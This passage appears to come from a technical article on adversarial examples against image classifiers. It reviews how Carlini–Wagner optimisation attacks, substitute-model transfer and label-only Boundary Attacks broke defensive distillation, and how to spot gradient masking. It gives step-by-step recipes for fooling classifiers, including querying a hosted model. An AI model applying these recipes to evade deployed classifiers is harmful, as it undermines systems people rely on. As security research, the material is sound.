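The attack has to search for a good c on any network, so it finds the smaller value without being told about the defense.

The margin loss isn't immune to every change of scale, however. Croce and Hein pointed out that an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still hide its gradients. For untargeted attacks they proposed dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

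$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

Here y is the correct class, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker tries to increase this ratio, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them. In tests on 43 defended networks, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better.

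### The L2 attack

The L2 attack is the basic one. It still has to keep pixels in the valid range, and Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to do this:

- **Projection** takes an ordinary step, then moves any pixel that has left the range back to black or white. This can interfere with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
- **Clipping** lets the stored values go out of range but clips them before the network sees them. A pixel that has gone far out of range then has a derivative of zero and can get stuck there.
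- **A change of variables** replaces each pixel with a new variable w that can take any value:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The attack can then search over w with no constraint at all:

$$\min_w \left\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

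The attack's well-known tanh change of variables contributed little to its strength, and the choice of objective mattered far more. With the margin loss and a random target, the average distance was 3.47 using the change of variables, 3.41 using projection and 4.11 using clipping.

Carlini and Wagner ran the search with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. When they compared objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran each search for 10,000 steps, although Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

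Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that produced the target label. With the margin loss on MNIST, values of c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but changed the image more. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

Gradient descent can also settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, the attack starts from several random points around the original image, none farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

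Finally, stored images allow only 256 brightness levels, so the attack rounds every pixel to the nearest one. Rounding can undo a very small change. When it did, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time until the example worked again, and this never failed. All their success rates are for the rounded images.

### The L0 attack

Gradient descent can't minimize L0 distance directly, because the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. The L0 attack instead runs the L2 attack repeatedly, allowing it to change fewer pixels each time:

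1. Allow changes to every pixel.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels to get an adversarial example x + δ.
3. Compute the gradient g of the margin loss at that example.
4. Score each allowed pixel by multiplying its gradient $g_i$ by its change $\delta_i$. This estimates how much the change to that pixel helped.
5. Restore the least useful pixel to its original value and freeze it there.
6. Run the L2 attack again, starting from the previous solution. Stop when it fails, and keep the last adversarial example that worked.

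In each run, the attack starts with a very small c, such as $10^{-4}$, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds. If c passes a limit such as $10^{10}$, the run counts as a failure.

(The paper tells the attacker to freeze the pixel with the smallest $g_i \delta_i$. Read literally, this would remove the most useful pixel, since a change that lowers the loss has a negative product. The accompanying explanation makes clear that the product should measure the reduction in the loss.)

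JSMA works in the opposite direction from the L0 attack. It starts with no changed pixels and adds two at a time, so it selects each pair before the later changes are determined. The L0 attack evaluates each pixel as part of a set of changes that already fools the network.

In the earlier example of three pixel pairs, where B and C reinforce each other, JSMA changes A first and ends up changing all three pairs. An attack that starts with all three changed would do better. Removing A would lose 6 points, while removing B or C would lose 7, so the attack would remove A and finish with four changed pixels instead of six.

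Elimination is still greedy, because a frozen pixel never becomes available again. The attack stops when it can't remove another pixel, but a different, smaller set may exist. The L0 attack can also brighten or darken the pixels it keeps by any amount, and it readjusts them all after every removal, whereas JSMA as Papernot and colleagues ran it turned its chosen pixels fully white and left them that way. Comparing the two attacks therefore tests more than the direction of the search.

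### The L-infinity attack

L-infinity distance causes a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that one change while another grows to replace it, and the search can go back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalized every change above a threshold τ:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (\delta_i - \tau)^+$$

The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack gets all the changes below it. The attack stops when it can no longer get them all below the threshold.

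### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner copied the architectures and training settings of the original distillation study and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each small dataset. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3, a network trained by others, and 1,000 images that it labeled correctly. The table gives the average distance for a random target. The success rate was 100% except where noted in the table.

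| Attack | Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New L0 attack | L0 | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA-Z | L0 | 56 | 58 | too costly to run |
| JSMA-F | L0 | 45 | 110 | too costly to run |
| New L2 attack | L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| New L-infinity attack | L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

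On MNIST, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as the new attack. The gap was wider for the hardest target, where the new attack changed 33 pixels on average, JSMA-F changed 100 and JSMA-Z changed 180. JSMA was therefore well short of optimal even on ordinary networks, contrary to the premise behind Papernot and colleagues' prediction that there would be no arms race.

The gap on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because Carlini and Wagner preferred to count whole pixels, while JSMA counts color values. Thirteen pixels could contain up to 39 changed color values, which is much closer to JSMA-Z's 58.

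Combey and colleagues later ran the L0 attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and also found a smaller gap between it and JSMA. The L0 attack made about 25 changes on average and succeeded 99.89% of the time. Under the usual limit on the number of changes, JSMA averaged 46 changes on their full test set and succeeded 85% of the time.

The new L0 attack is slow. Carlini and Wagner estimated that it took 2 to 10 times as long as their optimized version of JSMA, but that no attack needed more than a few minutes per example. Combey and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to make nine examples with it, compared with 100 seconds for their improved versions of JSMA.

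Those improved versions also came close to matching the L0 attack on a dataset of traffic signs. In an untargeted test, the best of them succeeded 99.4% of the time with an average of 15.5 changes, compared with 97.8% and 13.6 changes for the L0 attack. It also ran about 40 times faster than the L0 attack. Adding pixels greedily can therefore work well on an undefended network if the scores are good enough.

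Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing every time on ImageNet only because it required too much computation, so the result doesn't show that it would fail with enough time. Their own attack changed an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels in an ImageNet image, or less than 0.5%, compared with 2% on MNIST.

The L2 attack improved on Deepfool, the best earlier attack for that distance. Deepfool is untargeted, so the fair comparison uses the new attack's results for the easiest target on each image. The new attack changed MNIST images by an average L2 distance of 1.36, compared with 2.11 for Deepfool, and CIFAR-10 images by 0.17, compared with 0.85.

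The L-infinity attack was a much smaller advance. An existing method that repeats the fast gradient sign step in small increments did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, and slightly better against the easiest targets. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level, or 0.004. Their average change was this small for untargeted attacks, but it was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01, or about two and a half levels, for the least likely target.

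### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then trained distilled networks at T = 100, the temperature at which the original study had found the lowest attack success rates. All three attacks succeeded every time, even against the hardest target class. The table shows the average distance for a random target.

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
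|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The 100% success rate isn't directly comparable with the original 0.45%, because Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the size of the change. But the original limit of 112 pixels would have made little difference. On MNIST, even the hardest target required changing only 36 pixels on average. In the August 2016 version of the paper, the L0 attack changed an average of 31.4 pixels on a distilled network, with a standard deviation of 12.1, so 112 was more than six standard deviations above the average.

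The L0 attack also showed that the original estimate of the distilled network's robustness was far too high. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that the smallest change that alters an MNIST image's label was about 12 pixels without distillation and 108 with it. With the L0 attack, using the easiest target for each image, the figures are 8.5 and 10. The comparison is rough because the networks were trained separately and at different temperatures, but the increase from distillation falls from 790% to about 18%. The 108-pixel estimate was so high almost entirely because JSMA works poorly on distilled networks.

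### Temperature made no difference

Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one with both JSMA and the L2 attack. As in the original study, JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose. But the average L2 distance to an adversarial example with a random target showed no trend (its correlation with temperature was −0.05). If a high temperature had made the networks robust, that distance should have increased with temperature.

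This experiment is the most direct evidence against the defense because it compares the two attacks on the same kind of network while changing only the temperature. But it covered only MNIST and L2 distance. It also didn't compare distilled networks with undefended ones, so it can't rule out a small benefit already present at T = 1, perhaps from the soft labels or the second round of training.

### Was it "almost no value"?

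Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". They described the L0 and L2 attacks as slightly less effective on the distilled networks and the L-infinity attack as about equally effective. That summary is fair for MNIST, where the average distances rose by 19%, 25% and 13%, but too strong for CIFAR-10, where the L0 distance rose by only 15% but the L2 distance rose by about 80% and the L-infinity distance by 77%.

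(One entry in their results suggests the opposite. It gives an average L-infinity distance of 0.002 for the easiest targets on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, far below the undefended 0.0092. But this is only half of one brightness level, so it is almost certainly a misprint, possibly for 0.02.)

Separately trained networks gave similar results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) ran the L2 attack with random targets on 500 test images per dataset. Distillation raised the average distance by 12% on MNIST (from 2.005 to 2.240) and by 68% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.372 to 0.624). Two independent studies found the same large effect on CIFAR-10, so luck in training is unlikely to explain it.

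But a larger distance can also mean that the attack did a worse job on the distilled network, which is how JSMA produced its misleading result. To check this, one needs a figure from below: a distance within which no adversarial example exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* proposed an estimate of this distance called CLEVER. If the predicted class leads the target by a certain score, and the lead can shrink only so fast as the image changes, then the label can't change within

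$$\frac{\text{lead at the original image}}{\text{steepest slope of the lead nearby}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so rescaling alone can't improve the score. The steepest slope is hard to find. CLEVER estimates it statistically, without a guarantee, by sampling the slope at about half a million random points around the image.

For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 score from 1.227 to 1.340 on MNIST and from 0.146 to 0.307 on CIFAR-10. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* concluded that distillation makes networks more resilient. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which used proven lower bounds instead of estimates, also found that distillation raised the bounds, but training on adversarial examples raised them significantly more.

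The same CLEVER study found that distillation made networks slower to attack. An iterative version of the fast gradient sign method needed 500 steps to succeed every time on the distilled MNIST network and 250 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, whereas 50 were enough on the undefended ones. A measurement in the August 2016 version of Carlini and Wagner's paper may help explain this. On undefended networks, the direction of the fast gradient sign method often did 10 standard deviations better than a random direction. On a distilled network, it did only 1 standard deviation better, even after they divided the logits by the temperature. A single large step in that direction is therefore nearly useless on a distilled network, but an attack that recomputes the gradient after every small step can still succeed.

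So distillation probably made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat more robust, but from a very low starting point. Spread evenly over all 3,072 color values, an L2 distance of 0.33 is a change of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, and a distance of 0.60 is about 2.8, both of which are very hard to see. The cause of the gain is unknown because Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the temperature experiment on CIFAR-10.

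## Could the defense be broken without using its gradients?

The logit attacks of Carlini and Wagner needed the distilled network's derivatives. Researchers have also fooled distilled networks without using derivatives, by attacking a copy of the network, attacking an ordinary network trained for the same task, or searching at random with only the predicted labels as a guide. Distillation offers little protection against these attacks because it mainly changes the size of the logits and hardly changes the labels.

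### Attacking a copy

The inventors of defensive distillation had warned that an attacker could train a substitute for a network that they couldn't inspect. Working with Ian Goodfellow, some of them turned this idea into a practical attack, which they published at a security conference in 2017, and tried it on their own defense. The attacker only has to submit images and read the labels that come back:

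1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target network and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the images with those labels.
4. Use the substitute's derivatives to make one new image from each existing one, then go back to step 2 with the larger set.
5. After a few rounds, build adversarial examples on the substitute and submit them to the target.

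The new images in step 4 come from

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial F_{\ell(x)}}{\partial x}\right)$$

where ℓ(x) is the target's label for x, F is the substitute's output and λ is a step size such as 0.1. The formula moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output for its current label, so the target's answers help to show where its decision boundaries are. The set doubles every round, and 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

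The attack can work even when the copy is inaccurate. The team's first target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which labeled 94.97% of its test images correctly. One substitute began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and it reached only 67% accuracy. Even so, the target misclassified 78.72% of the images that the team altered with the fast gradient sign method on this substitute, at ε = 0.3. With a substitute that started from MNIST images, the rate rose to 84.24%.

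The team then trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, and attacked each with the fast gradient sign method, both directly and through a substitute. Distillation stopped the direct attack, but the transferred attack worked at every temperature. According to the team, distillation reduces the gradients near the training images, but the undistilled substitute still has the gradients the attack needs.

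Copying a distilled network by training a substitute on its labels in effect removes the defense. The labels don't show how large the network's logits are, and the substitute trains at temperature 1, so nothing makes its logits grow 80-fold. Returning full probabilities instead of labels would hardly change this, since nearly all of a distilled network's probabilities are close to 1 or 0.

These results show that a distilled network still has adversarial examples, but they reveal little about how close those examples are to the original images. A shift of 0.3 in every pixel is a large change. JSMA's examples also transferred poorly when the attack could change only a few pixels. On an undefended target, 14.70% transferred when JSMA could change up to 7.14% of the pixels (56 of 784), and 55.53% when it could change up to 28.57% (224 pixels), averaged over several substitutes. Even these rates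 required making JSMA keep changing pixels after it had fooled the substitute. The higher limit is twice the one in the original evaluation of distillation, so a transferred JSMA attack would probably have looked rather weak by that evaluation's standards.

Transferred attacks don't defeat every defense. The same team trained a network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. Transferred images with changes of the same size fooled it only 1.31% of the time. Training on changes half as large raised the rate to 38.54%. Training on large changes therefore gave some protection against this transferred attack, which distillation did not.

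### Attacking an ordinary network

Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled MNIST network without training a substitute to copy it. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network of their own and tried them on the distilled one. Unlike the substitute attack, this requires no queries to the target beforehand, but the attacker needs suitable training data.

Two networks trained for the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so an adversarial example that only just crosses the first network's boundary may not cross the second's. Increasing κ, the minimum margin by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit, pushes the example well past the first boundary and makes it more likely to cross the second.

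As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks, each on half of the MNIST training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When they distilled the second network at T = 100, the examples still transferred, but the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

Both values of κ refer to the logits of the ordinary network the attacker is using. On that network, a lead of 20 makes the target class about 485 million times as probable as the next most probable class. On a distilled network, whose logits are far larger, the same lead would be unremarkable.

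Carlini and Wagner noted the difference between 20 and 40 but did not explain it. The difference may reflect a small gain in robustness, which would fit their finding that the L2 attack needed changes about 25% larger on the distilled MNIST network. But doubling κ less than doubles the distance. In the earlier two-class example, the target's logit started 14 behind and gained 7 for every unit of distance. An attack with κ = 20 would stop after 4.9 units and one with κ = 40 after 7.7, an increase of about 60%.

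The distilled network's boundaries may also be in different places. Two ordinary networks trained by the same recipe probably resemble each other more than either resembles a distilled network. A change designed for one of them would then be less likely to fool the distilled network, even if some other change of the same size would fool it easily. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with so few networks, chance differences in training could also account for some of the gap.

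In either case, the attacker can respond by raising κ, but this requires a larger change to the image. The transfer results include the success rate at each κ but not the distance from the original image, so it's unclear how visible the changes were at κ = 40.

### Using only the labels

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an attack that needs no substitute, no training data and no class probabilities. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels, such as random noise, and works back toward the original image. It repeats two moves:

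1. Take a small random step sideways, staying about the same distance from the original.
2. If the network still gives a wrong label, take a small step toward the original.

The attack rejects any move that restores the correct label, so the image moves along the decision boundary and gradually gets closer to the original. Where the boundary is almost flat, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps if far fewer do and lengthens them if more do. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original.

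A saturated softmax can't affect this search, because the attack doesn't use the softmax output. But it can interfere with some other attacks that avoid computing derivatives, such as those that estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the class probabilities change. On a distilled network, the computer may round those probabilities to exactly 1 and 0 both before and after the change, so the estimated gradient is zero.

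Brendel and colleagues trained distilled networks using Carlini and Wagner's released code. The fast gradient sign method failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. The paper reports the Boundary Attack's results as median squared changes per pixel value, which the table converts into L2 distances. For comparison, the table also includes the average distances Carlini and Wagner found with their L2 attack, using the easiest target for each image.

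| Attack and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, MNIST | 1.68 | 1.81 | 8% |
| Boundary Attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 52% |
| L2 attack, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.7 | 25% |
| L2 attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 112% |

Brendel and colleagues called the distances on the two kinds of network "fairly similar" and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is right for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the distance rose by half. That increase is informative because the Boundary Attack uses no gradients. If the larger distances in the earlier tests had come only from badly behaved gradients, they should have disappeared here. They shrank but did not disappear, so distillation probably did move the CIFAR-10 network's boundaries a little farther from the test images. (A random search can also miss closer adversarial examples,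 so these distances are still upper limits.)

The gain has almost no practical value, because a distance of 0.20 averages less than one brightness level per color value.

The Boundary Attack needs a huge number of queries because it has so little information about the model. On ResNet-50, a large network for classifying photographs, it took about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge, while the L2 attack took about 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. An attacker can stop much earlier if the change only has to be too small to see, rather than as small as possible.

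### Can distillation make a network easier to fool?

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that an attack can sometimes break defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They used the fast gradient sign method to alter images on four kinds of network, including an ordinary one and one distilled at T = 50, and tested each set of images on all four. Their datasets were MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The distilled networks looked robust only when the attack used their own vanished gradients. Against images made from the other networks, they generally did no better than the undefended networks and often did worse.

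This is consistent with the slightly larger distances in the table. The Boundary Attack searches for the smallest change that fools a given network, whereas Ross and Doshi-Velez measured how often a network resists changes of a fixed size designed for a different network. A network can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Ross and Doshi-Velez also used a different architecture and did not test CIFAR-10, the dataset where distillation had seemed to help most.

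A small study of human perception, reported in Ross's *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), gives some further evidence. The researchers altered images of house numbers with ten small steps of the targeted sign method. When an image had fooled the ordinary network, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible digit 40% of the time. When it had fooled the distilled network, they did so only 1.7% of the time. Many of the changes that fooled the ordinary network therefore also made the image look like the target to people, while those that fooled the distilled network almost never did. For MNIST digits altered with JSMA, the two figures were close, at 2% for the ordinary network and zero for the distilled one.

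The comparison on house numbers may be unfair to distillation. The study's networks trained for four passes through the data, which made the undefended ones more robust than usual. Ross still concluded that distillation was not a "credible defense" against either attack.

Ross and Doshi-Velez were testing distillation as a rival to their own method, which reduces the gradients directly. It adds a penalty to the training error L:

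$$L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$$

The second term is large if small changes to the pixels would change the error a lot, and λ sets how much it counts. The original paper on defensive distillation had mentioned this penalty as another possible defense. Like distillation, the penalty is meant to make the network less sensitive to its input, but at the temperature at which the network will run. Unlike distilled networks, networks trained with this penalty were much more accurate than undefended ones on adversarial images transferred from other networks. That is encouraging, but the tests used only the sign methods and JSMA, not the stronger attacks that had broken distillation.

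### The revised defense

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel revised the defense and conceded that attackers could break the original by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended substitute or by using Carlini and Wagner's optimization attacks.

Their revision keeps the plan of training two networks in turn, but it changes what the first network teaches the second. Both networks now stay at temperature 1 throughout. The first network's job is to estimate how uncertain it is about each training image. It does this by keeping dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network, turned on after training while it makes N predictions for the same image. If the logits vary a lot from one prediction to the next, the network is uncertain:

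$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\left(z_j^m(x) - \bar z_j(x)\right)^2$$

Here $z_j^m(x)$ is the logit for class j in the m-th prediction, and $\bar z_j(x)$ is the average over all N predictions.

The second network has an extra output, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. Its training labels divide the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

$$k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}(x)$$

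Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9. An image with half the maximum uncertainty then gets a label of 0.55 for the correct digit and 0.45 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the second network learns to reject it.

Every other class gets a label of exactly zero. The original defense depended on soft labels that show which 7s look like 1s. The revision discards that information and the high temperature, keeping little except the name and the two rounds of training.

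To deal with very small changes, they added a term to the training error that involves the gap between the correct logit and its strongest rival, leaving out the outlier class. (As printed, the term is constant unless a wrong digit leads by more than 40, and then it rewards the mistake. The signs are presumably misprints, and the intention was to reward a lead for the correct digit.)

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revised defense only on MNIST. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered images as outliers. They counted the defense as successful if the network either gave an altered image its correct label or rejected it.

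Without a defense, the fast gradient method succeeded 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2%, and an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work 96.0%. The revised network handled a large share of the images from the first two attacks when the L2 distance was below 4. Above about 5, the changes began to alter the digit itself. The optimization attack still had an "evasion window" when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

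They also attacked the revised network through defended and undefended substitutes with the same architecture and training data. These attacks succeeded about as often as direct ones, which they took as a sign that the new version was less likely to be hiding its gradients. This test was a better check than anything in the original evaluation.

The test was still mild. It used existing attacks, and the only adjustment the paper describes for the new defense is that the attacker never chose the outlier class as a target. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, would actively avoid being classified as an outlier. It could include the outlier class's logit among those that the margin loss pushes below the target's, and adjust κ for each image to find the smallest change that escapes detection. The evasion window suggests that such an attack would have some success. Papernot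 and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

### Distilling from a robust teacher

Papernot and McDaniel suggested combining their method with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Researchers have since developed a different kind of distillation that starts with an adversarially trained teacher network. A second network, often a smaller one, then learns to imitate the teacher, usually on altered images as well as clean ones.

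Distillation from a robust teacher and defensive distillation both use a teacher's soft labels to make a network more robust, but the teacher in defensive distillation trains only on ordinary images and so has no robustness to pass on. The student of a robust teacher can gain robustness without any drop in temperature. The attacks on defensive distillation therefore don't show that this newer method fails, though a student network still needs its own tests because it may not inherit all of its teacher's robustness.

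## How can a tester tell robustness from hidden gradients?

Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. The team that attacked distilled networks using substitute models introduced the term. Their first example was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which has no useful gradients because it copies the label of the most similar training image.

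Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the flaw with a thought experiment in which a classifier that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now outputs only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to push the pixels. But the classifier still labels as "cat" every altered airplane that it mislabeled that way before.

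A gradient-based attack estimates the effect of a small change δ from the derivatives at the current image x:

$$F_t(x+\delta) \approx F_t(x) + \nabla F_t(x)\cdot\delta$$

If the gradient is zero, this estimate is the same for every δ, so it gives the attack no basis for choosing one change over another. This doesn't show that the network is robust, because whether an adversarial example exists depends on the labels of all the images within the allowed distance. A network that labels every image "airplane" has zero gradients and no adversarial examples, but the label-only classifier also has zero gradients and still has all its original adversarial examples.

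A defense can mask gradients by accident. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) says that defensive distillation and adversarial training both mask gradients, though neither was designed to. It also says that an attacker with more computing power can easily break both. That is misleading for distillation, because Carlini and Wagner's repaired JSMA searched single pixels instead of pairs and needed less computation than the original.

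### Three ways to lose a gradient

By 2018 most new defenses came with tests against strong iterative attacks, and many seemed to pass. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable, and found three kinds.

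Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because part of the defense has no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. One defense, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. This code jumps from one value to the next, so it has no useful derivative for gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but substituted a smooth ramp to compute derivatives. In its original tests on CIFAR-10, the defense had kept 50% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per color value, about 8 brightness levels. The new attack cut accuracy to 1% with changes half that size.

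Stochastic gradients come from defenses that add randomness, such as resizing and padding each image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so an attacker should average it over many draws. The resizing defense's designers had dismissed an attack over a large number of random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from the reported 32.8% to zero.

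Vanishing and exploding gradients usually arise when a defense runs a network many times in a loop, feeding each output into the next run. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to clean up an image before classification. Differentiating through all the runs is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient may be too small or too large to use. Since the cleaning step returns nearly the same image, the attackers treated its derivative as 1 instead of differentiating through the loop. Accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%. In other cases, an attacker can use a change of variables to search only among images that the loop does not alter.

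Of the 13 defense papers at the conference, nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially:

| Defense | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detection by local dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random pruning of activations | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
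| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |

The figures are for each defense alone, though some of the papers also proposed combining their defense with adversarial training. The two defenses that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at 0.015.

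The count of seven is slightly high. Ma and colleagues, who proposed the local dimensionality method, told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. High-confidence adversarial examples built on the original classifier also defeated it without any need to repair a gradient, so it is weaker evidence of masking than the other six.

Softmax saturation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The distilled network's derivatives vanish in the everyday sense, but in the final layer rather than over a long loop. In exact arithmetic they would be tiny but correct. When 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, they become wrong, which makes them shattered gradients caused by numerical instability. Saturation is also easier to get around than thermometer encoding, because an attacker can divide the logits by a constant and needs no approximation.

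### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
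5. Raising the limit on the size of the change doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, an attacker with an advantage does no better than one without it. An attacker who can read the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse is not using the weights well. An attacker with no limit on how much the image may change can replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 3, so an attack without that limit should always succeed.

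The distillation experiments suggest two more signs: gradients of exactly zero, and measured robustness that changes when someone merely rescales the logits.

### Diagnosing the distilled network

| Sign | Evidence from distilled networks | Visible in 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box beats white-box | The fast gradient sign method failed directly but worked through a substitute | No |
| Unlimited attack falls short of 100% | JSMA-F, with no limit, succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images at T = 100 | No |
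| Larger limit doesn't help | JSMA-F's rare successes took about three changes | No |
| Random search beats gradients | The Boundary Attack worked where the fast gradient sign method failed | No |
| Single step beats iteration | No clear case, since both kinds of attack failed | No |
| Gradients at or near zero | The average derivative was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Yes |
| Robustness follows the scale of the logits | JSMA's success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.45% at T = 100 | Partly |

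Papernot and colleagues could have run the transfer test with little extra work. They had already made 863 successful adversarial examples on their undefended MNIST network and only needed to test the distilled network on them. JSMA's examples transfer poorly when the changes are small, but the direct attack on the distilled network succeeded only 0.45% of the time, so even a 5% transfer rate would have been a sign of hidden gradients.

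With the limit of 112 features, testers couldn't see that the attack would fail even without a limit, because a robust network would also produce a low success rate under that limit. Wiyatno and Xu provided the evidence in 2018 by removing the limit. Even then, JSMA has a handicap, because the version that brightens pixels can't erase a stroke. But the same unlimited attack succeeded every time on networks distilled at T = 1, so the handicap doesn't explain the failure at T = 100.

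Comparing single-step with iterative attacks would not have revealed the problem, because both leave the image unchanged when every derivative is zero.

Plain random sampling might also have missed the adversarial examples. It is much cruder than the Boundary Attack, which is a guided search. If adversarial examples fill only a tiny fraction of the space around a digit, 100,000 random points close to the digit may all miss them.

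The tiny gradients were visible in 2015. A truly insensitive network would also have them, but they should still have raised doubts about the attack, because JSMA chooses pixels by ranking these gradients.

The published curve showed the attack's success rate falling as the temperature rose, which a working defense would also produce. Readers could not recognize this as a sign of hidden gradients unless they knew that a higher training temperature mostly enlarges the logits, and Carlini and Wagner did not publish that until July 2016.

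A tester can now run a cleaner version of this check without training anything, by multiplying or dividing all of a finished network's logits by a positive constant and repeating the attack. Rescaling changes no labels, so any change in the success rate comes from a fault in the attack. In the test described earlier, Croce and Hein did this to a CIFAR-10 network, dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000.

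### A loss that ignores scale

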